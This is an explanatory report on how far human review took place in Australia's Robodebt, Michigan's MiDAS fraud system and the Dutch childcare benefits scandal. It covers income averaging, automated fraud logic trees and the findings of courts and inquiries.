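# Nominal human review in Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

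## The three schemes and what counts as human review

In the Robodebt, MiDAS and Dutch childcare benefits cases, public agencies used automated systems when accusing benefit recipients of owing money or committing fraud. Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to issue fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. In the Netherlands, the benefits office of the Tax Administration wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents in the years up to 2019. From 2013, the office used a statistical model to choose which applications its staff would check.

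In much of Robodebt's online phase, the department raised debts without an official first looking at the case. In Michigan, on the agency's final count, software alone resolved most of the fraud findings. A common account of the three schemes, that officials reviewed the accusations but deferred to the computer, therefore fits only some phases. Training officers to distrust software would not help in cases that no officer sees.

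### From a discrepancy to a debt

A benefit overpayment is the amount an agency pays a person beyond their legal entitlement. It can arise without dishonesty. Income support usually falls as earnings rise, so the correct payment depends on what the person earned over a short period, which is a fortnight in Australia and a week in Michigan. Commissioner Catherine Holmes observed that recipients often had irregular earnings and that their pay periods did not necessarily match the benefit fortnight, in the overview of her inquiry's findings that Tasmanian Times published in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Some inaccuracy was hard to avoid. Dutch childcare benefit carries a different risk because the state pays it in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, partly from family income. A family can therefore end the year owing money because its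 income rose.

To establish fraud under Michigan law, an agency must show that it overpaid a claimant and that the claimant caused the overpayment by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission.

Agencies look for overpayments by data matching, which means comparing records that two bodies hold. Suppose an employer has told the tax office that it paid someone $12,000 in a year, but that person declared only $10,000 to the benefits agency. The computer flags the case because the figures differ. (A flag can also come from a high risk score, as it did in the Netherlands.) The person may have under-reported wages while on benefits, or may have earned the other $2,000 in months without a benefit claim, in which case nobody owes anything. The flag gives the agency a reason to ask which happened, but the agency has to find out from payslips, the employer or the person concerned.

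In a default decision, the agency's system or staff automatically rule against a person who has not given an acceptable reply by the deadline. In all three countries, this could happen to people who had never seen the agency's question. Michigan gave claimants 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper mail, then found that those who had not replied had committed intentional fraud. In Australia, the agency based a debt on the tax record if the person did not reply. Dutch parents could lose benefits if they did not send the papers the office had requested, or if the office failed to record them properly.

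### The schemes in outline

Robodebt began as a budget measure that the Australian government adopted in May 2015. The Department of Human Services compared recipients' declarations with employers' reports to the Australian Taxation Office, targeting 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13. Ministers expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The system followed fixed rules. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, it used income averaging, which spread the reported earnings evenly over the fortnights of a longer period and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. Pilots ran in 2015, and the online platform opened fully in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate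 results or comply with social security law. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and it later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

MiDAS came out of a budget crisis. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor general found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency wanted faster decisions and more revenue. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to reverse a culture in which officers hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too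 punitive.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS ran on fixed rules. Its programmers arranged them as logic trees, chains of if-then steps that turned a claimant's answers, or failure to answer, into a decision. The software could open a case, send the questions, decide on fraud and begin collection, a process that the parties to the lawsuit called auto-adjudication. The cases from this period involved 49,910 people, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement from the unemployment agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. That number covers everyone the unemployment agency accused, including people whose fraud findings survived re-examination, so it does not measure false accusations. The unemployment agency's director ordered auto-adjudication off in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud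 too often, as the judge recounted in the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. A $20 million settlement with about 3,000 claimants followed in January 2024.

The Dutch case is older and less tidy, and software played a smaller part in it. The benefits office has administered childcare benefit since 2005. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The law required the office to pay within eight weeks, generally before it could check anything, and to reclaim anything paid in error later. The regulator found a growing emphasis on fraud from 2011 onwards, which intensified after a criminal group used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits on a large scale.

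From 2013, the Tax Administration used a statistical model, called the risk classification model, to give each new application or change a score between 0 and 1. Staff built the model from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Also from 2013, a team of officials from several parts of the Tax Administration, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), looked for organised abuse. People led the CAF's work and did not need a risk score to suspect someone.

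The office also demanded repayments out of proportion to the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all the benefit it had received, Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). By mid-2021 some 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, government services and the legal system, Dutch News reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The breadth of that blame is one reason not to treat the scandal as the product of an algorithm. Another is that the office had been administering and reclaiming benefits for eight years before it had the model.

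### Absent, nominal and substantive review

A flagged case could go to a compliance officer in Australia, a claims examiner in Michigan or a caseworker in the Netherlands. Whether this counts as human review depends on what the officer did, and could have done, before the decision took effect.

Review is absent when no official examines the case before that point. For example, a Michigan claimant may have moved house since drawing benefits. MiDAS sends a questionnaire to the old address, the deadline passes, and the software runs the logic tree, usually at night, and issues a finding of intentional fraud. The notices also go to the old address. The claimant has 30 days to appeal, but an appeal comes after the decision and depends on the claimant knowing about the decision.

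Nominal review means that an official handles the case but lacks the information, time or authority to reach a different result. This also happened in Michigan, where examiners could make fraud findings themselves but worked from the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who followed the tree for the claimant who had moved would have found fraud, as the software did, and the file would have carried an employee's name.

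Australian practice before Robodebt is the plainest example of substantive review, in which an official weighs the evidence and can change the result. The department had matched its data with the tax office for years and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to supply more detailed payment records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. The automated matching could flag a file wrongly, but the checks gave the officer a way to detect the error.

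Signs of human activity in a file do not establish which category applies. MiDAS logged each stage of a case with either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the software had advanced the case by itself. A named employee might only have clicked a button to record that no reply had come in the post, leaving the software to decide on fraud that night without anyone reviewing the accusation.

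This probably explains part of the disagreement over how many Michigan cases had no human decision. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported more than 20,000 auto-adjudicated cases and roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement". Three months later, the agency's parent body reported on 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. A computer program had resolved 40,195 of them, or 64 percent, and the agency had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator. The federal court recorded a far lower estimate from the agency, that about 14.8 percent of findings potentially came from auto-adjudication.

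These figures cannot all describe the same thing. The May figure counts any staff involvement, while the August figure depends on how the agency originally resolved the case, so a case that an employee opened but the software decided could be classified differently in each. The 14.8 percent may cover only cases that ran automatically from start to finish, though the court did not explain how the agency arrived at it. The August count is the best guide to who decided, because the agency made it after going through all the cases. It is the basis for the statement that most MiDAS findings were made without an official. Anyone who prefers the lower estimate would have to move many cases from absent to nominal review. The claimants who sued made a similar change, dropping their original allegation that the agency hardly ever used human review and arguing instead that the review was cursory at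 best.

Australia's online phase is easier to classify because the department designed it to keep staff out of the process, and the savings depended on that. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. Some had never replied. Others had confirmed the annual earnings figure on the screen, which was often correct, without any warning that the system would then average it to calculate a debt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as writing that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

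The table sorts the main phases by what happened in the typical case.

| Scheme and phase | How the agency reached the decision | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, before 2015 | An officer checked the file and sought details from the recipient and the employer | Substantive |
| Australia, 2015 pilots and manual version | Officers handled cases, but the tax record became the debt if nobody replied | Nominal where there was no reply |
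| Australia, online phase from September 2016 | Software averaged the earnings and raised the debt | Mostly absent |
| Australia, later versions to November 2019 | Extra staff dealt with enquiries; averaging remained the fallback | Absent or nominal |
| Michigan, 2013–2015, cases that software resolved | Logic trees produced the finding | Absent |
| Michigan, 2013–2015, cases that went to an investigator | An examiner acted, with the same logic trees as a guide | Often nominal |
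| Michigan, after August 2015 | Only trained staff could find fraud | Substantive in intention |
| Netherlands, applications with high risk scores, 2013–2019 | A caseworker tested the application against the legal rules | Substantive in form, nominal where papers were missing |
| Netherlands, CAF investigations from 2013 | Officials raised the suspicion themselves | Not a check on a computer's result |

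The Dutch caseworkers are the hardest to classify. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the state secretary for finance said that caseworkers knew neither the risk score nor why the model had selected an application. Amnesty International treated this as a defect, because an officer who does not know what looked wrong cannot easily tell a parent what to correct. The common explanation that reviewers defer to the algorithm is also harder to apply here, since caseworkers could not defer to a score they had not seen. They did assess applications against the law, and payment followed their conclusions. But when documents did not arrive, or the office had failed to record them properly, benefits were cut without justification, and a caseworker with an incomplete file had little basis for reaching a different conclusion.

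Human review was also absent in the Dutch system for applications with low risk scores, which the office approved and paid automatically. More than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

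## Robodebt: how a tax record became a debt and what officers could do

Before 2015, compliance officers at Centrelink, the department's income support service, treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to make inquiries. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes their process. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who examines complaints against federal agencies. Officers took up about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 likely overpayments each year because the department could not afford the staff to do more.

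An officer started with the information the department already held, which resolved some discrepancies. For example, a recipient might have declared wages from "Maccas" while the tax office listed the employer as McDonald's. A search of the business register or a phone call would show that both records described the same job. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips. If the payslips didn't arrive or settle the matter, the officer used the department's statutory powers to obtain payroll records from the employer, showing what it had paid each fortnight. The officer decided whether the person owed anything only after entering the fortnightly amounts in a debt calculator called Multical.

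The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee. This required the officer to decide separately that the person had refused or failed to provide income information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income, and had no reasonable excuse.

Officers sometimes used averaging as a last resort. Departmental guidelines allowed them to spread an annual figure over the debt period only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. In the same guidelines, the department warned that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year and was entitled to the full benefit for the rest, an error that Robodebt later produced in large numbers.

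### From the tax record to the debt notice

In February 2015 the department gave ministers a proposal that, according to *Justice for Robodebt*, treated tax data as "primary evidence" and no longer just as the trigger for a review. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes this as the main departure from earlier practice. The tax record was now enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could rebut it.

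Suppose a woman works for the first half of a financial year, loses her job and claims income support for the second half. She truthfully declares no earnings while on benefit. Her employer reports one total for her wages to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as her period of employment, since employers did not have to be more precise. Some years later, in October 2016, the department's software flags her case because the tax office's figure for her earnings is larger than Centrelink's.

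The department writes to her online government account, or to the last address it holds, and gives her 21 days to go online and confirm the employment information. The letter doesn't include the compliance team's phone number, so she cannot ring them. The Royal Commission found that staff had left the number out, after receiving "behavioural insights", to make people respond online.

The screen shows her employer's name and the amount it paid her. She could correct the details or break her wages down by fortnight, but the total is right, so she confirms it. The software then averages her earnings, as it would have done if she had not replied. If she had entered her pay for only some of the fortnights, the software would have spread the rest of the total over the others.

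She also answers a question about whether any personal factors affected her ability to declare her income correctly. If she answers no, the software adds the penalty automatically. Glenn pointed out that this question came before people knew they had a debt, so someone who believed she had declared everything correctly might not give it much thought. The department then issues a debt notice that, according to the Royal Commission, does not explain the calculation. The department takes repayments out of her benefit if she still receives one, and otherwise can send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

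No officer has looked at her case. If she had given an answer outside the range the software accepted, the system would have logged an "error" and an officer would have looked at it. The officer could fix the error and return the case to the software, or assess the evidence by hand. If the answer still seemed unreasonable and the officer could not verify it, the department used the tax figure.

### How averaging creates a debt

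The calculation has two steps:

**Averaged income per fortnight** = earnings the employer reported ÷ fortnights in the period the employer gave

**Apparent debt** = the sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (benefit paid − benefit payable on the averaged income)

The following example is simplified. The real income test included concessions, such as working credits, that it leaves out.

Suppose the woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claims A$500 of benefit in each of the next 13, when she has no work. She can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls (the free area), and she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (the taper). She has no income while on benefit, so A$500 is the correct payment and she owes nothing.

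Her employer has reported A$13,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. On an income of A$500, her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200. The software therefore calculates that she was entitled to A$300 a fortnight and was overpaid by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of A$2,600, and the penalty adds A$260.

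The result depends heavily on the employment dates the employer reports. If the employer had reported that she worked only for the first 13 fortnights, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each of those and nothing in the rest, and the software would have found no debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method as dividing annual pay among all the fortnights of the year, but the software used whatever period the employer had given, which was often the full year. Even accurate start and end dates did not always prevent errors. Glenn gave the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break, and whose employer reports one continuous period from the first day to the last.

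Averaging could also make a debt too small. Someone who drew A$500 in every fortnight of the year and concealed the same A$13,000 would owe A$450 for each of the 13 working fortnights, or A$5,850. Averaging gives A$200 for each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. Glenn accepted that some people came out ahead, and asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, which it had not. By then the department was sending out notices at a rate that had reached 20,000 a week, with no estimate of how often they would lead to a wrong debt or by how much.

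### The pilot and the four versions

Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, lists four versions of the programme after the pilot. Their names vary slightly between official documents. For example, Services Australia calls the third version "Employment Income Confirmation", while the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the inquiries that followed the scandal, calls it "Employment Income Intervention". The "PAYG" in the first version's name stands for "pay as you go", the Australian system of taxing wages as employers pay them.

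| Version | Dates | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | From April 2015 | Calculated debts from tax data, in some cases during the recipient's call |
| PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention | From July 2015 | Spoke to people who rang; averaged by hand if the answer was missing or incomplete |
| Online Compliance Intervention | Limited release July 2016; full release September 2016 | Dealt with answers the software rejected and some requests for reassessment |
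| Employment Income Confirmation | From February 2017 | Also took over disputed and more complex cases |
| Check and Update Past Income | From 2018 to November 2019 | Dealt with enquiries, with averaging still the fallback |

The pilot covered about 2,600 people in two stages. Only 40 per cent contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those chose to proceed with the tax office's figures. Officers therefore had better earnings information in at most about a fifth of cases. The Royal Commission called the results alarming. If the full scheme followed the same pattern, 60 per cent of its planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

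Of the first eight appeals from the pilot that the department finalised, two depended on information it had held before it contacted the person. Eight appeals are too few to estimate how common this was, but similar complaints came up repeatedly once the programme expanded.

The manual programme is the most useful version for judging what software changed. Officers handled 100,000 discrepancies, doing by hand what the department was designing the online system to do. They no longer asked employers for payroll records, and the department replaced its legal notices with a letter asking people to call. If a recipient did not call, or gave an incomplete answer, the officer averaged the tax figure. The department had removed the most important check on a debt a year before the online system opened.

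Recipients who did ring still spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation, tell them what was needed and enter the information correctly. Glenn thought the managers of the online project had failed to recognise how much this conversation mattered. They had also overlooked that the cases released into the online system probably included more people who owed nothing, because the department had already worked through the discrepancies with the highest risk.

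This second point weakens one of Glenn's more reassuring findings. In about 20 per cent of online cases, the recipient gave an explanation and the department raised no debt. The share in the manual reviews of 2007 to 2010 was 17 to 26 per cent, and Glenn took the similarity to mean that the new process was no worse at separating discrepancies from debts. But if the online cases were lower risk, a careful process should have cleared a larger share of them. The 20 per cent also leaves out people who owed nothing but did not manage to show it, such as the woman in the example.

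### What an officer could change

During the first online version, the department tried to keep recipients away from its staff. An internal message in September 2016 described the online channel as the preferred method. Staff were supposed to refer anyone in difficulty to a compliance helpline, but some files carried the note "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account". Glenn found this note on the record of a man he calls Mr R, who said staff had sent him back online after he told them he did not know how to use the system.

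An officer who took up a case could reduce or cancel the debt if the recipient supplied the right evidence. Ms D, a casual worker with three employers, accepted the tax figures online and received a debt of A$2,203.24. She asked for a reassessment through the website. By her account, she received a text message at 2 am the next morning saying that the department had reviewed and upheld the debt. The hour suggests that no officer had examined anything. She handed in her payslips and asked again, and a specialist recalculated the debt from her actual earnings and reduced it to A$332.21. This last reassessment was a substantive review, but Ms D got it only by persisting, after she had already received the debt.

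Mr J's case concerned much less money. He told the Ombudsman's office that he had phoned about a possible overpayment, and that a staff member, after some investigation, said there appeared to be an error in the calculation and he did not need to do anything. The call lasted more than 47 minutes. Two days later he received a letter asking him to repay A$92.28. The Ombudsman's office did not investigate the complaint, so it is unclear whether the staff member could not stop the debt or could have but did not. The department removed the debt after Mr J told staff his earnings, and conceded that several officers had been unable to explain how the system had calculated the amount.

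Ms H's case is the most revealing because an officer made a decision on it and the evidence was in the department's own records. She had left a job in November 2010, moved house and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax record showed her working for the same business for the whole of 2010-11. The software averaged her income over the year, and her debt for two financial years came to A$5,874.53.

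In November 2016 Ms H told the department that she had left the business, and uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer considered the case on 23 November and decided she had worked there all year. Debt collectors wrote to her in early December. When she phoned, staff sent her back to the website, and a second compliance officer told her she needed payslips or a letter from the employer. She had already tried to get payslips, but the business had changed hands several times. She asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer itself and was told that this was her responsibility.

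Centrelink had contacted the employer six years earlier. A document on her record showed that the business had confirmed on 6 December 2010 that she left on 26 November. In January 2017 the department reassessed the case by hand and reduced the debt to zero.

The department told Glenn that staff had made a series of errors. Under its own procedure, Ms H's statement that she no longer worked for the business should have halted the online process and prompted an officer to call her. The software was also supposed to exclude fortnights for which the department had already verified someone's income. The department's explanation may be correct, but it does not explain why two officers in turn looked to Ms H for proof that their own department held, when an officer under the old procedure would have started with the file.

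### Officers' objections and the department's replies

Some officers said they had been told not to consider evidence that people owed nothing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised the problem with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," she wrote (quoted in Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023). She described this as being asked to commit a fraudulent act.

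When Taylor complained, the online system had not yet opened and officers were still calculating debts themselves. She described nominal review in its clearest form, in which the officer had the case and could see the evidence but had been told to disregard it. Deference to computers does not explain this, since the instruction came from management and at least one officer objected to it in writing.

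Taylor tried again in February 2017, when she emailed the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell. She was concerned that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme, and told her there had been "a very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. Ministers were publicly maintaining that the system had not changed, a claim the Royal Commission later called a falsehood. Taylor retired in mid-2017 and gave evidence to the Commission in December 2022. According to The Canberra Times, her warnings had gone unheeded.

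By the time of her email, others had gone to the press. On 10 January 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes he had dictated a response that did not address whether debts were incorrect. Nine days later the campaign group GetUp and the main public service union released an anonymous letter from a compliance officer. Knaus (2017) reported its contents in the Guardian article *Centrelink staff told not to fix mistakes in debt notices*.

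The officer mainly alleged that staff could correct an error only if the recipient pointed it out. They could not consider payslips the recipient had already given Centrelink, or earlier proof that the recipient had not been working. Staff who corrected a mistake anyway would have their work returned as wrong and would have to cancel the correction. In the letter, the officer said, for example, that staff had to let the software count meal, laundry and uniform allowances as income, even where an officer had excluded them in an earlier review. They also could not remove the penalty when it plainly should not apply, and had to tell the recipient to lodge a separate appeal.

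The Royal Commission's report summarizes a whistle-blower's allegations to the same effect. The summary lists five main sources of incorrect debts. Four concern the calculation: employers counted twice, income that should have been exempt, wrong figures for past benefit payments, and penalties charged without grounds. The fifth is the directions to compliance officers, which inhibited them from correcting the other four. In particular, officers could not check the automated results "against evidence previously provided by the person or their employer".

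The department rejected these accounts. Its spokesman, Hank Jongen, told the Guardian that the letter did not accurately represent how the system worked and that "some staff do not welcome technology driven change". He said recipients could confirm or change their details online and that intensive support remained available for those who needed it. The department also said the system sent anomalies to staff for review.

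That last reply was true of answers that the software rejected, but it did not cover cases like that of the woman in the example. She confirmed a correct annual total, so there was no anomaly for anyone to review. The reply also left the allegation about earlier evidence unanswered. An anonymous letter released by opponents of the scheme would be weak evidence alone, but the Guardian confirmed its claims with a senior official who had recently left Centrelink, and another compliance officer had told the newspaper much the same the month before. Taylor made a similar complaint under her own name, and Ms H's file shows that officers overlooked earlier evidence. The restriction was probably real, although the letter's claims about scale, such as employers being counted twice hundreds of times a day, are harder to confirm.

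The department introduced a manual check in 2017, and the Royal Commission treated this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The Commission also called the department's media statement, which had dismissed the whistle-blower's claims as incorrect, "specious" because it mentioned neither the known problems nor any steps to address them. These passages appear in the extracts that Self Employed Australia published.

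The department paused the online system in January 2017 and made further changes from February. It put the helpline number in its letters, allowed 28 days for a reply and began accepting bank statements through the online system. Officers now had to step in when a recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had neither payslips nor bank statements, or reported certain kinds of income, such as compensation or allowances for expenses. The department still did not routinely ask employers for pay records. Glenn recommended that it use its powers to do so when a recipient had genuinely tried to get the records and failed.

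The department also continued to use averaging. Someone who confirmed a correct annual total disputed nothing and met none of the conditions for an officer to intervene. The revised screens at least showed her a provisional debt, and she had 14 days to correct her details or telephone before the department applied the tax figure.

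## MiDAS: fraud findings by fixed rules, with and without an examiner

Robodebt's software estimated how much a person had earned. Michigan's unemployment agency also used software to decide whether a person had meant to deceive it. The most detailed account of how it did so comes from a 2017 lawsuit against agency officials and three contractors, including FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency and managed the project. The plaintiffs were five former claimants: Patti Jo Cahoo, Kristen Mendyk, Khadija Cole, Michelle Davison and Hyon Pak. In December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process stage by stage when he refused to let the five sue on behalf of everyone the agency had accused.

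### From a flag to a seized tax refund

A case could begin in two ways. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and flagged anyone who had both wages and benefits in the same quarter. This would include someone who stopped claiming as soon as they found a job halfway through the quarter. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped drawing benefits. A former employer could also object to a claim, for example by telling the agency that the person had resigned, and an employee would then open a case by hand.

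The agency asked employers to break down each quarter's wages by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS split the total equally across the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt's software spread earnings over fortnights. In her partial dissent in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Judge Alice Batchelder gave the example of someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March. That person would appear to have earned $100 in every week of the quarter.

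Cole believed that her wages had been spread evenly across weeks in this way. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks between April and June 2014, and that it had overpaid her by exactly $362 in each. A steady wage could produce the same figures, so they don't prove that her wages were spread. The agency demanded $4,706 for those weeks, plus a penalty of $18,824. Lawson accepted that spreading wages could be a reasonable way to investigate an overpayment, but thought it neither fair nor impartial to find fraud on that basis alone.

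MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Employees could carry out every stage except this one. In the form, titled "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification", the agency wrote that a question had come up about the person's eligibility, but did not disclose what it suspected or why. It listed the penalties for false statements and warned that it would decide on the available information if the claimant did not reply, but did not warn that it would treat silence as fraud.

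Once the claimant had replied, or the deadline had passed, MiDAS used the logic tree to decide the case and sent out the results. Two of the documents had the same title and form number but often different case numbers. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid the person. In the other, it said the person's actions indicated an intention to mislead, but didn't say why. A third document listed the money due. For a first finding, the penalty was twice the overpayment if that was below $500 and four times otherwise, with interest of 1 percent a month.

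If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If no payment came, it asked the state and federal tax authorities to hand over the person's tax refunds. The agency could then take money from the person's wages. Employees took part in this last step, but they checked only whether the person had fallen behind on payments. Debra Singleton, who ran the collections unit, testified that the unit was not responsible for whether a finding was right. When people called with questions about the decision, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

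The appeals court's majority described MiDAS's findings as internal and interim because a claimant could still protest before losing any money. That description is fair for claimants who protested, but for everyone else the finding became final after 30 days, and no later stage required an official to look at the evidence.

### How an answer became proof of intent

MiDAS was not programmed to judge whether someone had meant to mislead the agency. Its logic tree relied instead on the answers to two questions: whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers. Batchelder described the consequences of each.

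| Answer to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Needed the money | Intentional fraud |
| 2. Had not received the pay when reporting | Overpayment by mistake |
| 3. Reported net pay instead of gross | Overpayment by mistake |
| 4. Did not understand how to report earnings or the reason for leaving a job | Overpayment by mistake |
| 5. Thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
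| 6. Someone else reported for the claimant | Intentional fraud |
| 7. Someone else filed the claim | Intentional fraud |
| 8. Other | Case left the automatic path |
| No reply by the deadline | Intentional fraud |

Answering "no" to the first question made no difference. A claimant could deny having lied, explain that a relative had filed the claim for them, and still receive a finding of intentional fraud. The first answer on the list is also poor evidence of fraud, because most people who claim unemployment benefits need the money, whether or not they qualify.

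The answers also do not fit the question because, as Batchelder pointed out, they make sense only as reasons for having understated one's income. A claimant who had reported everything correctly could choose only "Other". Clayton Tierney, who directed the MiDAS project, testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the form.

Claimants could add a statement and evidence, and the appeals court's majority counted this in the agency's favour. But Batchelder concluded that the software ignored them unless the claimant had chosen "Other". On her account, a person who ticked the first answer and attached payslips showing they were entitled to every payment would still have received a fraud finding.

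When the US Department of Labor examined the agency's practices in 2015, it found that in most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed, software had made the decision because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. An unreturned form may mean that a person moved house, overlooked a message or chose not to reply, but it is very weak evidence of what they intended when they reported their wages, perhaps several years before. The appeals judges were divided on whether two officials had immunity from the claims, but the majority agreed with Batchelder that letting a program make findings about intent "does not make sense".

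Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who later ran its policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the fraud-finding logic trees. He wanted the agency to base findings on "competent material and substantial evidence". By August 2015, employees were reporting that MiDAS had attached fraud to matters such as registration and late filing, which ordinarily raised a question of overpayment at most. These reports led the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to switch off automatic fraud decisions.

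Tierney, however, testified that he and Geskey had looked into an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and had not found one. The logic tree partly supports his testimony, since four of the eight answers led to a finding of mistake. But those answers helped only claimants who returned the form and chose one of them.

### What an examiner could add

The design specifications for MiDAS let the agency choose, for each type of issue, whether the software would decide it, guide an employee through it, or leave it entirely to an employee. The agency could therefore have left fraud decisions to its examiners and still used the system. It chose to let either the software or an examiner decide, and gave both the same logic trees.

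Davison's case best illustrates this. Her former employer objected to her claim, alleging that she had quit, while she maintained that it had laid her off. An employee opened an investigation on 7 October 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an address in Flint that she had probably left. In November a letter to the same address came back as undeliverable. On 29 December she phoned the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter. Nobody sent the questionnaire again. On 15 January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $6,962.

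The software did not make this decision. Employees' names appear beside every relevant entry in the case log except the one that records the case moving into the queue for a decision. Chris Corey, a claims examiner, swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved the result.

By then the agency had a returned letter and a new address, both good reasons to doubt that Davison had seen the question. An examiner conducting a substantive review would have sent the form again or phoned her to ask. Corey reached the result the logic tree prescribed for anyone who had not replied. He swore that he had relied on the information he "would have had at the time", which sounds more like a reconstruction from the file than a memory of weighing it. Davison won a late appeal in May 2017.

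Her case is hard to explain as an examiner trusting a computer too much. The agency itself had made the rule that silence meant fraud, and FAST's programmers had coded the rules it gave them. An examiner following the same written instructions without a computer would have reached the same result.

### Who decided: the evidence of "batch"

Each entry in the MiDAS log listed either an employee's name or "batch", meaning the software, and marked one of six stages: created, opened, pending fact finding, pending adjudication, determination issued and issue closed. The move from "pending adjudication" to "determination issued" matters most for establishing who decided a case, because an examiner had to weigh the evidence before then. An employee's name beside an earlier stage shows only that someone started the case or prepared it for a decision.

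Employees opened the cases against all five plaintiffs, so Batchelder overstated the automation when she wrote that the agency ran its whole fraud process without any employee involvement. FAST and CSG were also wrong to call auto-adjudication a "myth". They argued that the agency's examiners had decided at least four of the five cases and that "batch" processing had automated a purely ministerial step.

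Mendyk's file is hard to reconcile with that argument. She had drawn benefits from July 2011 to March 2012, and the agency made three fraud findings against her between November 2013 and January 2014. A user called "wisemans 1" opened the cases. "Batch" then issued the decisions and, seconds later, closed the cases, all between 8 pm and 1 am. Lawson described these entries in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on whether the plaintiffs could sue FAST and CSG. Katherine Potter, who reviewed the file as the agency's witness, nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the findings. Lawson found it curious that she had not addressed the "batch" entries.

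The more likely explanation for the timing is that an employee prepared Mendyk's cases and the software decided them. The log was meant to show the name of whoever had made the decision, and at that point in her cases it showed "batch". An examiner might instead have decided during the day and left MiDAS to issue the paperwork overnight, but there is no note or testimony from an examiner who remembered considering her intent.

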